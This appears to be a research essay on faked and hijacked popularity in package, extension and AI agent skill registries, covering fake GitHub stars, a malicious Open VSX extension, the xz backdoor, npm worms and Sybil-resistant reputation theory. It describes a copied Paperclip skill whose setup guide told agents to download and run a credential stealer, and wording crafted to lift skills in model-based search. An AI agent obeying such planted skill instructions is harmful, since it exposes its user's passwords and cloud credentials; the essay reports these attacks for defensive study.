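Saha and colleagues measured how far wording alone could lift a skill in search results. They added a short passage to each of their 100 skills and ranked the altered version against the top 20 skills in its category. It reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%. The top-three result is stronger, because chance would put a skill in the top three about 15% of the time and in the top ten about half the time. When the researchers had prepared the passage for a different search model from the one doing the ranking, without access to the inner workings of either, it reached the top ten only about half the time, roughly what chance would give.

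They also tried a ClawHub-style score that counted downloads. An altered skill with an average number of downloads beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases. They then compared altered skills that had no downloads with the 50 newest skills on ClawHub. The altered skills won 94% of the time at launch but only 40% an hour later, most likely because the real skills had begun to collect downloads while the altered ones stayed at zero. If so, the few downloads a new skill gets in its first hour were often enough to outweigh the altered skills' better wording, and an attacker could forge that many in seconds on an unprotected counter. ClawHub's current search may give downloads less weight than this score did.

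### The missing experiment

The findings conflict less than they appear to. Shen and Sood raised a package's popularity count but barely changed its position, and they detected no effect. Silverfort used false downloads to move a skill to first place in its category, and agents then ran it thousands of times. Among people, the effect of the count alone seems to depend on the stakes. It influenced visitors choosing free songs by unknown bands, but not students spending money on songs they had time to hear. Position mattered in both experiments that let people buy.

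What an agent sees depends on the registry. If search results include download counts, the agent can weigh them like any other text. If the results contain only names and descriptions, a false count can affect the agent only by changing which skills appear and in what order. The experiments on models mostly tested claims in the publisher's own text. Wang's exploratory test came closest to testing a rating displayed by a registry. It used a label that gave a tool three stars and called it a commercial partner. The label made five models 13 to 42 points less likely to choose the tool, but the test can't separate the effect of the stars from that of the words "commercial partner".

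Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomises rank in a live skill registry, which would settle the matter. A registry could show harmless skills that had passed its checks in slightly different positions to different visitors and compare the installs. It could also hide the counts from a random half of visitors to separate the effect of position from the effect of the count. Every count shown would be true, which would avoid much of the ethical difficulty that kept Shen and Sood's doses small. *Culling the Herd* shows that a company can run this kind of test on paying customers for months.

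The number of installs needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4% difference, like the one for films, a registry would need about 10,000 installs in each group. For a 50% difference, about 100 in each would do. (Both figures assume that installs are independent of one another. In practice they come in bursts, so the registry would need more.)

Researchers could test agents without a live registry. Shen and Sood propose giving coding agents the same choice of packages while randomly varying the star and download counts, which would show how an agent interprets counts it believes come from the registry. A laboratory test can't show how often agents search for skills rather than install one their user has named. Researchers would need the registries' logs to measure that.

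## What do package and extension registries show about fake and stolen popularity?

Package and extension registries are older than skill registries, and attackers exploit popularity there in two ways. Some fake it with bought stars, inflated download counts or thousands of empty packages created to make one another look popular. Others take over software that people already use, by stealing an account or becoming a maintainer, and then change what it contains. Sybil resistance can limit the faking, but it doesn't protect against a trusted package whose owner or contents change, because the package's users are real.

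### How StarScout finds bought stars

Sellers openly offer GitHub stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. Some users trade stars with one another, and at least one project has offered gifts to people who starred it. GitHub forbids all of this. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) measures how common it is using StarScout, a program the researchers built. They ran it on the public record of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which includes 326 million stars.

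StarScout looks for accounts that have starred exactly one repository and done at most one other thing, in that repository on the same day. Sellers' throwaway accounts fit this pattern, but so do the accounts of real people who join GitHub, star a friend's project and never come back. StarScout therefore ignores these matches unless a repository has at least 50 suspect stars.

It also looks for groups of accounts that keep starring the same repositories at about the same time, a pattern called lockstep. A group of accounts U and a set of repositories R are in lockstep if:

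- U contains at least 50 accounts;
- R contains at least 10 repositories;
- each repository in R received stars from at least 25 of the accounts in U within some period of 30 days.

The 30 days and the 25 accounts can be different for each repository. People with similar interests star many of the same projects, but they seldom do so within a month of one another for ten projects. A seller's accounts do, because the seller reuses them and has promised each customer quick delivery.

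Searching for every such group among 326 million stars would take far too long, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, a fast algorithm that can miss some groups. Facebook has used it against fake likes. CopyCatch starts with a few repositories, adjusts the time window for each, and looks for the largest group of accounts and repositories that fits.

These two searches found 6.0 million suspected fake stars on 26,254 repositories, and the lockstep search found 4.93 million of them. Many of the repositories had probably not bought stars, since fake accounts also star well-known projects, apparently as camouflage. To exclude such projects, He and colleagues kept only repositories where fake stars made up more than 10% of all-time stars and where, in at least one month, there were more than 50 fake stars and they outnumbered real ones. That left 18,617 repositories, about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million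 suspected fake stars, which were a little over 1% of all stars in the period.

### How often StarScout is wrong

Hao He and colleagues tested StarScout on the Stargazer Ghost Network, a malware operation that other researchers had already exposed. StarScout detected 81% of the network's 847 repositories and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. Every repository in that test had more than 50 stars from suspicious accounts, so the test doesn't measure how well StarScout finds smaller orders of fake stars.

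The rate of false accusations is harder to measure, because nobody outside GitHub can confirm that a star is fake. As a proxy, He and colleagues checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025.

| | Flagged by StarScout | Random comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repositories gone | 90.42% | 5.03% |
| Accounts gone | 57.07% | 3.54% |

A gap this large suggests that most of the flagged repositories had broken some rule, though not necessarily the rule against buying stars. The evidence on accounts is weaker, because more than four in ten of those flagged were still open. They might belong to real people, or they might be fakes that GitHub had missed. The low-activity signal is also unreliable without the final filter, since only 14% of the repositories it flagged before filtering were gone. He and colleagues point out that even if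 StarScout were 99% precise, it would wrongly flag about 180 repositories, and they advise against punishing anyone on its evidence alone. GitHub could check suspected cases against private data such as IP addresses.

Sellers could also stay under the lockstep thresholds by delivering stars slowly or by never using the same accounts together for more than nine customers. He et al. cite earlier research in which sellers of Facebook likes escaped similar detectors by imitating ordinary users. On GitHub, about 15% of the accounts in the fake campaigns also uploaded code and created repositories, and the researchers could not always tell whether those accounts belonged to real people. Detection still has some value against careful sellers because evading it takes more accounts or more time per star.

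Outsiders can run this kind of search on GitHub because it publishes who starred what and when. A skill registry could run it on its own records, but outsiders often couldn't. On skills.sh, nobody can look back for machines that acted together, because the site discards its fingerprints. ClawHub ties stars to accounts, but the search would need a threshold much lower than 50 stars there, because most listings have none and an attacker has no reason to buy that many.

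### What the stars promoted, and for how long they helped

Most of the repositories with fake campaigns had disappeared before He and colleagues could read them, and the public activity record includes repository names but not files. The deleted repositories typically advertised pirated software such as Photoshop, bots for trading cryptocurrency, or cheats for computer games. He and colleagues infer that most contained malware, because repositories with similar names that were still online did. One posed as a blockchain application and ran hidden code that stole cryptocurrency. At least 109 of its 111 stars were apparently fake.

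The researchers then read a random sample of 299 surviving repositories, excluding any that had reached GitHub's trending page or had links to published packages. Spam and phishing (tricking people into running or revealing something) made up 31% of the sample, tutorials and demonstrations 20%, AI projects 15%, tools and applications 13%, and blockchain projects 10%. Many of the AI projects were code for research papers or products from start-ups. People who buy stars for such projects may want to impress investors or employers rather than spread malware.

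Fake-star campaigns on GitHub became much more common in 2024. In July of that year, about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had such a campaign. Few repositories with fake-star campaigns reached the places where developers look for software to build on. Hao He and colleagues found only 78 on GitHub's trending page, although their archive covered just five programming languages. Another 229 had links to packages in registries such as npm and PyPI, and about 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them.

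He et al. fitted a statistical model to each repository's monthly star counts to see whether fake stars attracted real ones. In the model, doubling the fake stars a repository gained in one month is associated with about 5% more real stars the next month, while doubling the real stars is associated with about 29% more. The increase associated with fake stars is smaller in the second month, and after that, repositories with more fake stars gain slightly fewer real ones.

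These are correlations. An inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and neglect the project, which would produce the later decline without the stars causing it. The model also predicts stars, not downloads, and Shen and Sood's experiment found no detectable effect on downloads. Even a benefit of less than two months is long enough for a criminal, since about 84% of the repositories with fake campaigns were active for less than ten days and most therefore never reached the period when the stars would have become a liability.

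### A false extension above the real one

In June 2025, a blockchain developer in Russia lost about $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a malicious extension for Cursor, an AI code editor (Kaspersky, 2025). The developer wanted syntax highlighting for Solidity, a language for writing programs that run on a blockchain, and searched for "solidity" in Open VSX, the public registry where Cursor gets its extensions.

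The false extension came fourth in the results with 54,000 downloads and the real one eighth with 61,000, according to Securelist's *Code highlighting with Cursor AI for $500,000*, an investigation by Kaspersky's research team. Besides downloads, Open VSX considered ratings, verification and how recently the publisher had updated an extension. The attackers had updated theirs on 15 June and the real developer on 30 May, and Securelist attributes the false extension's higher rank to that difference.

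According to Securelist, the count of 54,000 downloads was probably inflated. It didn't put the fake extension at the top of the list, but it seems to have mattered, because the developer clicked the first extension listed with a large number of downloads. The attackers had copied the real extension's description, so the text didn't reveal the fake. When the colouring didn't work after installation, the developer assumed it was a bug to look into later. Meanwhile, the extension installed software that let the attackers control the computer.

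Open VSX removed the extension on 2 July. A day later the attackers published another with the real extension's exact name and a publisher name that replaced a lowercase "l" with a capital "I", which looks the same in Cursor's font. It soon showed about two million downloads, roughly 33 times as many as the real one, but ranked eighth in the search results, just below the real extension in seventh. Other ranking factors evidently limited how much the downloads raised its position, but a person comparing the two seemingly identical listings would still have seen a far higher count on the copy.

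Securelist doesn't explain how the attackers raised either count, so it is unclear whether they forged requests or used many accounts. Securelist also documents only one victim. But the case does show that a registry can protect its download counter and still have a ranking that attackers can influence with almost no effort, because anyone can publish an update. ThaiCERT's *Malicious VSX Extension “SleepyDuck” Found* reports that a later fake Solidity extension on Open VSX had 14,000 downloads, which may also have been inflated.

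### Packages made to earn tokens

The attackers in these cases wanted people to install something, whereas those who flooded npm in 2025 wanted to earn money from a higher score. tea.xyz is a blockchain-based scheme that rewards open-source developers with cryptocurrency tokens according to measures of how much their packages matter. A developer claims the reward by including a small file, tea.yaml, that links a package to a cryptocurrency wallet.

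The farmers used programs to generate packages, with copied code or almost none, and publish them to npm. The packages listed one another as dependencies, meaning software they needed in order to run. A dependency from an unrelated project is good evidence that somebody finds a package useful, much as a link from another website counts as an endorsement in PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. But one person can publish both a package and the projects that depend on it. A hundred empty packages that each depend on the other 99 create 9,900 apparent endorsements without any outside users.

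AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* reports that Amazon's security researchers began using a new detection rule on 24 October 2025 and had identified more than 150,000 packages by 12 November. They looked for tea.yaml files, predictable names, cloned code, circular chains of dependencies and accounts that published at automated speed. A tea.yaml file alone doesn't show that a package is malicious, because honest developers in the scheme have one too. Like StarScout, the method relied on signs that many apparently separate packages or accounts had a common origin.

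Another research team had reported 15,000 such packages in April 2024. Some of the tenfold growth since then may reflect Amazon's better detection. AWS calls the packages malicious but says they contained no overtly harmful code. They mainly wasted npm's resources and made real software harder to find. AWS doesn't report how much money the farmers made.

The fake participants in this case were packages, which far outnumbered the accounts that published them. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* mentions an earlier count of roughly 80,000 packages from 18 accounts, an average of more than 4,000 each. Checking that every account belonged to a different person would have made little difference. A score based on dependencies has to limit how much one publisher's packages can raise each other's scores. Paying people for high scores makes the problem worse,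 because it gives them a reason to fake popularity even when they have no malware to spread.

### How false names won control of xz

With good enough identity checks and sensible limits on each publisher, a registry could make most bought stars, forged downloads and farmed dependencies worthless. These measures would not have protected xz, a data-compression library that many Linux systems include, because its popularity was real and the attacker spent a little over a year becoming one of its maintainers.

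*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the attack from mailing lists and code records. Somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless improvement in October 2021, followed by others. From April 2022, an account named Jigar Kumar complained that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was taking too long to accept Jia Tan's work. Dennis Ens joined in, and both urged Collin to let somebody else take over. Collin, who ran xz as an unpaid hobby and had little capacity for it, replied that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and published a release in March 2023.

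The attack began on 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan hid malicious code among the project's test files. A release the next day included a script to build this code into the library. On some Linux systems, the code created a backdoor in SSH, the standard program for controlling a computer remotely, that let the attacker run any command without logging in. The script was in the package that Jia Tan distributed but not in the public source code, so anyone who read only the source would have missed it.

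Debian, a major version of Linux, then received requests under other unfamiliar names to adopt the latest release. It did so on 27 March. The next day Andres Freund, a developer who had found the backdoor while investigating a fault, reported it to Debian. This was 33 days after the first malicious release, and the backdoor had not yet spread beyond test and development editions of the main Linux distributions.

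Securelist names Jia Tan, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens as identities used in the 2022 pressure campaign. Many of the campaign's email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so Cox believes somebody invented them to pressure Collin. If so, this was a Sybil attack aimed at one person's judgement instead of a popularity count. Three accounts are far too few for a tool like StarScout to detect. Requiring proof of identity might have exposed them, but volunteer projects don't usually do that.

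The false names don't fully explain how Jia Tan gained access. Jia Tan also did useful work for two years to earn it, and any system that awards reputation for good contributions would have scored Jia Tan highly.

### Hijacked npm accounts

Stealing an existing maintainer's account takes much less time. On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for sending requests over the web. According to Datadog Security Labs, axios had more than 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depended on it.

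Its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, later explained how the attacker got in, and Solar Designer (2026) posted extracts from the explanation to a security mailing list. Saayman says people posing as a company's founder and staff invited him to a convincing Slack workspace, with what he presumes were fake profiles of colleagues and other open-source maintainers. They then held a video meeting, during which he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The "update" was malware that gave the attacker control of the computer and access to his npm account. Fake identities also helped make this attack convincing, but it did not involve npm's download counts.

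When users reported the malicious axios versions on GitHub, the attacker used the hijacked account to delete their reports. So a stolen account can give an attacker control over honest feedback as well as the software. Another member of the project alerted npm, which removed the versions after about three hours.

Shai-Hulud, a worm (self-copying malware) that spread through npm in September 2025, automated this kind of theft. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for credentials. If it found a token that allowed publishing to npm, it could release infected versions of the developer's own packages, which then spread the worm to their users. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, including some from the security company CrowdStrike. A week later, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025),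 from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, put the total at over 500.

ChainDrop, a descendant of Shai-Hulud, was faster. It began on 4 August 2026, when attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a library for storing data. StepSecurity counted 444 infected packages and 2,212 infected versions in under four hours. (Totals differ with the time of counting. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* gives over 1,300 versions.)

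The first infected versions also passed a check meant to catch tampering. npm can display a package's provenance, a signed record of the repository and build process that produced it. Muncaster (2026) explains in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that the attackers put their code into the project's main source on GitHub and let its normal release process publish it. The provenance was therefore valid, because it correctly identified a source that the attackers controlled.

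### How many people did the stolen packages reach?

Reports of these attacks usually quote the packages' normal download figures, which are much larger than the number of victims. Axios normally gets about 1.8 million downloads in three hours, but many of those would have been of older versions. According to VentureBeat, the security company Huntress confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its own customers, which is the firmest figure for actual harm. The first infection came 89 seconds after publication. Huntress protects only a small part of the world's computers, so the total number of compromised systems must be higher, but nobody seems to have measured it.

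The figure of "two billion monthly installs" for the ChainDrop packages should be read with similar care. Most of that total comes from keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, whose weekly downloads StepSecurity gives as just over 150 million, 149.9 million and 147.6 million. These figures are so close because the packages work together and one installation commonly fetches all three. Counting each such installation once would probably bring the total below a billion a month. The infected versions were also the newest for only a few hours, so most of a month's installs would have been of safe versions.

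Even with these corrections, the attackers reached far more machines than a new listing with a forged count is likely to. Each user had to choose O'Reilly's fake skill. People had installed axios and keyv long before the attack, often unknowingly because another package depended on them, and their computers then fetched the new version automatically. An attacker who steals a popular package therefore gains more from the installations that already depend on it than from its ranking.

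### Skills that changed after they were listed

Agent skills have the same weakness. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker exploited it on skills.sh in July 2026 with copies of skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai, imitating the real paperclipai, and copied the whole Paperclip project into it. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July, when they were still clean. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets.

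The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. They referred the agent to the setup guide only for installing or starting Paperclip, so a person who read only the main file would not have seen the dangerous command. The guide also told agents not to use the genuine installation method.

On the day of the change, the leading skill ranked eighth on the site's 24-hour trending list. By 2 August the family's install counters totaled more than 1.7 million. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and their repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

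The 1.7 million figure adds together the install counts of several skills that shared a repository and referred users to one another, so, as Zenity Labs stresses, it is not the number of people affected. Individual skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each, so if most people installed the whole family, the number of separate installations would be closer to 300,000. Even that may be too high, because skills.sh removes duplicates only within an hour. One automated system that reinstalled six skills every hour could add 144 installs a day.

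The attacker may also have forged some or all of the count. One of the copied skills already showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the attacker created the repository. Zenity Labs doesn't explain where these installs came from or say that the attacker faked them, but Orca Security's test showed that a marketplace could accept install reports from anyone. Some of the installs may instead have come from users who confused the copy with the original.

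TechRadar described the attackers as waiting until the skills had a solid download count before adding malicious code. The dates suggest a less patient plan. The skills were clean for only six days after they appeared, and the six leading ones showed 46,600 installs between them on the day they became malicious. Most of the 1.7 million came later, while the skills were already dangerous. Zenity (2026), announcing the same research, reported another malicious skill that stayed undetected for several months, passed 250,000 installs and reached the top 150 of a leading registry. (Zenity launched a free skill-checking service in the same announcement.)

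The Paperclip attacker also published two packages on PyPI with much the same password-stealing code. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed up for three weeks. Part of the reason may be that the packages contained the harmful program itself, while the skills contained only an instruction to fetch it.

### What an honest count leaves open

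If the registries had counted each real user exactly once, the second Solidity extension would have lost nearly all of its two million downloads, but the real users of the Paperclip skills would still have received the malicious setup guide.

Better counting might give attackers more reason to steal established packages, since they could no longer fake popular ones. The evidence so far doesn't show whether attackers switch methods, but the axios and ChainDrop cases show that some already have the skill to steal popular packages.

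A registry could show how many installs the current version has had beside the total for the listing. Users would then have seen that the malicious version of axios was minutes old and almost unused. But this would help only people and agents that look before updating, and only for a short time. By 2 August, most of the Paperclip installs had come after the skills turned malicious, so a count for the current contents would have looked almost as reassuring as the total. Pinning and waiting periods deal with the change more directly because they prevent or delay installation of the new version, however popular the package is.

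## Can any reputation system be safe when identities are free?

Even if a registry counts each account only once, an attacker can inflate a tool's count by opening more accounts. Computer scientists and economists studied this problem long before skill registries existed, and found that if accounts are free, no useful ranking that treats all accounts alike can be safe from fake ones. The solutions all treat some accounts differently, for instance by checking who owns them or by choosing in advance whom to trust.

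### Telling two accounts apart

The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about peer-to-peer networks, where ordinary computers share files or storage without a central server. Such a network might keep copies of a file on several machines for safety, but the copies give no protection if one machine is posing as all of them. Douceur asked how a participant can tell whether two others are distinct when it knows them only through their messages.

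The model favors the defenders by assuming that every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and everyone can use strong cryptography. Cryptography can prove that an identity is the same one as yesterday, but not that two identities have different owners, because anyone can generate as many keys as they like.

Without an authority to vouch for identities, the only direct test is to set a task that one participant could not manage alone, such as solving several hard puzzles at once. Douceur proves four limits on such tests:

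- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system must admit can pass as ρ participants (rounded down).
- If the system tests identities at different times, one attacker can create any number of them by using the same computer again. With a puzzle that takes ten seconds, that is 8,640 identities a day.
- If the system accepts anyone for whom q accepted identities vouch, an attacker who obtains q identities can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others.
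- If honest participants don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even the weakest attacker can present a different identity to each group of q participants. With 1,000 honest participants and ten vouchers required, the attacker gets 100 identities.

So the tests work only if everyone has nearly equal resources, the whole system tests all identities at once, and accepting an identity requires more vouchers than there are attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network. This is a practical judgement rather than a proof, but it is hard to dispute for a registry whose users range from students with old laptops to companies with data centres.

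A skill registry has a central operator, which could check identities itself. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. The survey adds that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, and the authority must also find and revoke stolen identities. *Distributed Computing Column 43* notes that Amazon runs its whole rating system, yet people can still rate products there through false accounts. To stop them, a site must link accounts to people by verifying private information such as credit card numbers.

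Many systems rely on somebody else's identity checks instead, sometimes without their designers realising it. Douceur describes a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses. Its security therefore depended on the organisations that hand out addresses, and a proposed privacy feature for the internet would have undermined that security. ClawHub similarly relies on GitHub accounts to identify publishers, and its March rule against repeat downloads relied partly on internet addresses. StarScout's findings suggest that GitHub doesn't limit people to one account each.

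### Why newcomers have to earn trust

An attacker can also drop a false identity once it has a bad reputation and return under a new one. Researchers call this whitewashing. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out what a community gives up to discourage it.

In a 1999 draft, Friedman and Resnick model a large population whose members meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points, and the victim loses 1. Everyone can see the full record of every name. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Players can change names for free, and a cheat who returns under a new name looks exactly like a newcomer.

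If names were permanent, players could punish a cheat in the next round, so almost everyone would cooperate. But a cheat who can get a new name for free can escape punishment by rejoining under it. The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single case of cheating. In theory that would deter everyone, but one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for the whole community.

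A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate, but established players cheat them some of the time, just often enough that nobody gains by cheating and starting again. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. The average payoff per round, ignoring mistakes, is then:

1 − α / (2 − α)

Full cooperation would give 1. The dues reduce this to about 0.95 when α is 0.1 and about 0.89 when α is 0.2. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do noticeably better when the population is large, fewer than 30% of players leave each round, and mistakes are rare but do happen. They also show that in any equilibrium that does nearly as well, almost all of the cheating must be against newcomers. Honest newcomers suffer too, because nobody can tell them apart from cheats who have returned under new identities.

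In a skill registry, the dues might be a low rank for new publishers or a delay before their skills appear in search. The model probably understates how much of a burden they would be. A cheater in the model gains only one extra point, whereas a malicious skill can steal passwords from thousands of machines, so dues high enough to deter its publisher could also drive honest newcomers away. Everyone in the model also sees cheating as soon as it happens, but users of the TrojanPony skills had little reason to suspect anything. Dues would hardly have stopped Jia Tan, who in effect accepted them for two years.

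Friedman and Resnick also consider entry fees, and certificates that would give each person a single pseudonym in a community without revealing who they are. With such certificates, newcomers would no longer need to accept poor treatment while they build a reputation.

### Copying the whole network

A registry could tolerate false accounts if they had no influence on its rankings. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) investigates which scoring rules can achieve this. These rules, called reputation functions, take a trust graph and give each node a score. The nodes are accounts or listings, and the links between them record trust, use or payment.

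A reputation function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of links. In computer scientist Traupman's formulation, relabeling the nodes doesn't change their reputations. A download chart is symmetric because every account's download counts equally. Basic PageRank is symmetric too. It gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages, but those ranks come only from the pattern of links.

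A reputation function is rank-sybilproof if nobody can use extra identities to match or overtake a participant ranked above them. The attacker can link the false identities to one another in any pattern, but can't create new links from honest participants. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof, except trivial ones that give everyone the same score.

Suppose a network has four accounts. Ben, Cal and Mal all trust Ana, Ana trusts Ben, and nobody trusts Mal. The registry's rule ranks Ana first and Mal somewhere below. Mal then opens four new accounts, named Ana 2, Ben 2, Cal 2 and Mal 2, and links them to one another in the same way as the originals. A symmetric rule must give Ana 2 the same score as Ana, because the two differ only in name. Mal therefore owns an account that ranks level with Ana.

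The argument applies to any symmetric formula, so a cleverer one won't help. Ignoring groups of accounts disconnected from the main network won't help either, because Mal can use the original Mal account in both halves, which joins the real network to its mirror image.

Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016) give a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function is safe in every network even if the attacker can add only one false identity. An attack therefore doesn't always require copying the whole network, which would take many accounts for a registry of 65,000 listings and all their users. Both versions are worst-case results and don't measure how much an attacker would gain in a typical network. On a download chart that counts each account once, 580 accounts are enough to overtake a ClawHub skill with the average 579 downloads, however many other listings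 and users there are.

The theorem covers rules that use only the links. A registry could also consider how old an account is, what it has paid or whether anyone has verified its owner. An attacker would then have to reproduce those things, some of which take money or time. So a registry can't make a global download chart sybilproof by improving the formula alone, but it can make false accounts harder to create.

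### Scoring from a chosen starting point

An asymmetric function gives at least one node a special role. It might compute trust from the viewpoint of the person asking, or from a seed, an account or listing the registry trusts from the start. Mal can copy the seed along with everything else, but the calculation still starts from the original. A registry could use the same seeds for everybody, so the ranking doesn't have to differ between visitors.

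One such function uses maximum flow. It treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust, and a node's score is the most that could flow to it from the seed. Cheng and Friedman showed that this function is value-sybilproof, so no extra identity can score higher than the attacker's single account did before. All of the attacker's accounts are behind the same links from honest participants, and adding accounts or links behind them doesn't increase the trust that can flow through.

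However, maximum flow is not rank-sybilproof, as Loiseau's slides state. Attackers can't raise their own score but can sometimes lower somebody else's. Suppose the seed gives 2 units of trust to Mal and 1 to Ana, and Mal gives 2 to Ana. Ana's score is 3, with 1 unit coming directly from the seed and 2 through Mal. Mal then splits into two unlinked accounts, one that receives the seed's trust and one that gives trust to Ana. No trust now reaches Ana through Mal, so her score falls to 1, below the first account's 2.

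| | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 3 | 1 |
| Mal's best account | 2 | 2 |

This attack works only against participants who depend on the attacker for some of their trust. Mal could get the same result without a false account by no longer trusting Ana.

PathRank ranks nodes by the length of their shortest path from the seed, with closer nodes ranking higher. According to Loiseau, it is both value-sybilproof and rank-sybilproof. False accounts can't shorten an attacker's path from the seed. The attacker can break paths that pass through their own account, but that only hurts nodes farther from the seed, which already ranked lower.

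PathRank achieves this by ignoring most of the evidence. If all links are the same length, a skill that one seed recommends will outrank a skill that a hundred trusted users recommend from one step farther away. A seed that endorses a malicious publisher by mistake puts that publisher near the top. New publishers whom nobody near the seed knows will rank low or have no rank, which again puts honest newcomers at some disadvantage. Attackers can still manipulate some asymmetric functions, including some random walks that start from seeds.

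### Limiting what an attacker gains

Even a value-sybilproof score doesn't limit how many well-scored identities an attacker can have, because the definition considers each identity separately. In the maximum-flow example, Mal could place a hundred accounts behind the same link from the seed, and each could have a score of 2. None would beat Mal's original score, but a hundred publishers with respectable scores could fill a page of search results, much as the near-identical ClawHavoc listings could. To prevent this, a registry would need to make the accounts share the 2 units of flow, as some flow-based voting systems do.

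Whether a reputation system can be safe also depends on how a successful attack is defined. In 2011, Seuken and Parkes proved that reputation systems meeting three particular requirements can't prevent "strongly beneficial" Sybil attacks, an especially profitable kind. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) found that this result no longer holds under a more rigorous definition of the attacker's benefit. They then proposed a minimal set of requirements for resisting such attacks, which are stricter than Cheng and Friedman's.

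Another approach is Sybil tolerance, which accepts that some false accounts will have influence and limits how much their owner gains. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse propose it for decentralised systems in *MeritRank* (2022). They argue that no such system can both resist Sybil attacks and work with any kind of reputation data without relying on a trusted party. A skill registry can rely on one more easily than a peer-to-peer network can, because its users must already trust its operator to some extent.

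*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a protocol with a limit of this kind for people who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. In the worst case, each user's total loss grows more slowly than the average number of interactions per user and doesn't depend on the number of users. The average loss per interaction therefore shrinks as people interact more. The guarantee also holds separately for every group of honest users, so people with incompatible tastes can use the same system.

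A limit on average losses suits a community where each bad interaction does little harm, such as one where people exchange small favours. It gives much less protection to someone choosing a skill, because a single malicious skill can steal all of that person's passwords the first time it runs.

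## How do random-walk trust scores limit false accounts?

Unlike PathRank, scores based on random walks use all the links in a trust graph. Their protection is less strict, because false accounts can still raise their owner's score somewhat. But if the walks start from trusted accounts, the attacker's total gain depends on the attack edges, which are the links from honest participants to accounts the attacker controls. Opening more accounts behind the same links does not increase that gain.

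### How PageRank and EigenTrust spread trust

PageRank and EigenTrust both redistribute trust in rounds. In each round, every account splits most of its trust equally among the accounts it links to, and the rest goes back to a fixed set of starting accounts. After enough rounds the amounts stop changing, and they become the scores. The score xⱼ of account j then satisfies:

xⱼ = α × Σ (xᵢ / dᵢ) + (1 − α) × vⱼ

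The sum runs over every account i that links to j, and dᵢ is the number of accounts that i links to. The constant α, often 0.85, is the share of trust that follows links. The last term is the restart, where vⱼ is the share of restarted trust that account j receives.

The formula also describes a random walk. A walker follows a random link with probability α and otherwise jumps to a starting account. An account's score is the fraction of time the walker spends there.

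Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012) explain in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* that the walker restarts at a random account in PageRank, but only at seeds in EigenTrust, a method for peer-to-peer networks.

### One small registry, scored twice

Suppose a registry has three honest accounts, Ana, Ben and Cal. Ana trusts Ben and Cal, Ben trusts Ana, and Cal trusts Ana and Mal. Mal is an attacker with six false accounts. Mal trusts all six, and they all trust Mal. The link from Cal to Mal is the only attack edge. Let α be 0.8.

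If the walker can restart anywhere, each of the ten accounts gets a tenth of the restarted trust, or 0.02. Ben and Cal also each get half of what Ana passes on, so each scores 0.02 + 0.4 × Ana. Ana gets everything Ben passes on and half of what Cal passes on, so Ana = 0.02 + 0.8 × (Ben + Cal/2). Solving these equations gives Ana 0.085 and Ben and Cal 0.054 each, which leaves about 0.81 for Mal's seven accounts.

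If Ana is the only seed, all 0.2 of the restarted trust goes to Ana. Ben and Cal now each score 0.4 × Ana, so Ana = 0.2 + 0.48 × Ana, which gives Ana = 0.385.

| | Restart at any account | Restart only at Ana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 8.5% | 38.5% |
| Ben | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cal | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Mal | 38.2% | 17.1% |
| Mal's six false accounts together | 42.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacker's total | 80.8% | 30.8% |

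With uniform restarts, Mal hardly needs Cal's link. Without it, Mal's accounts would still hold 70% of the trust, because they are seven of the ten accounts that receive restarted trust. With the link and 96 false accounts instead of six, they would hold 98%.

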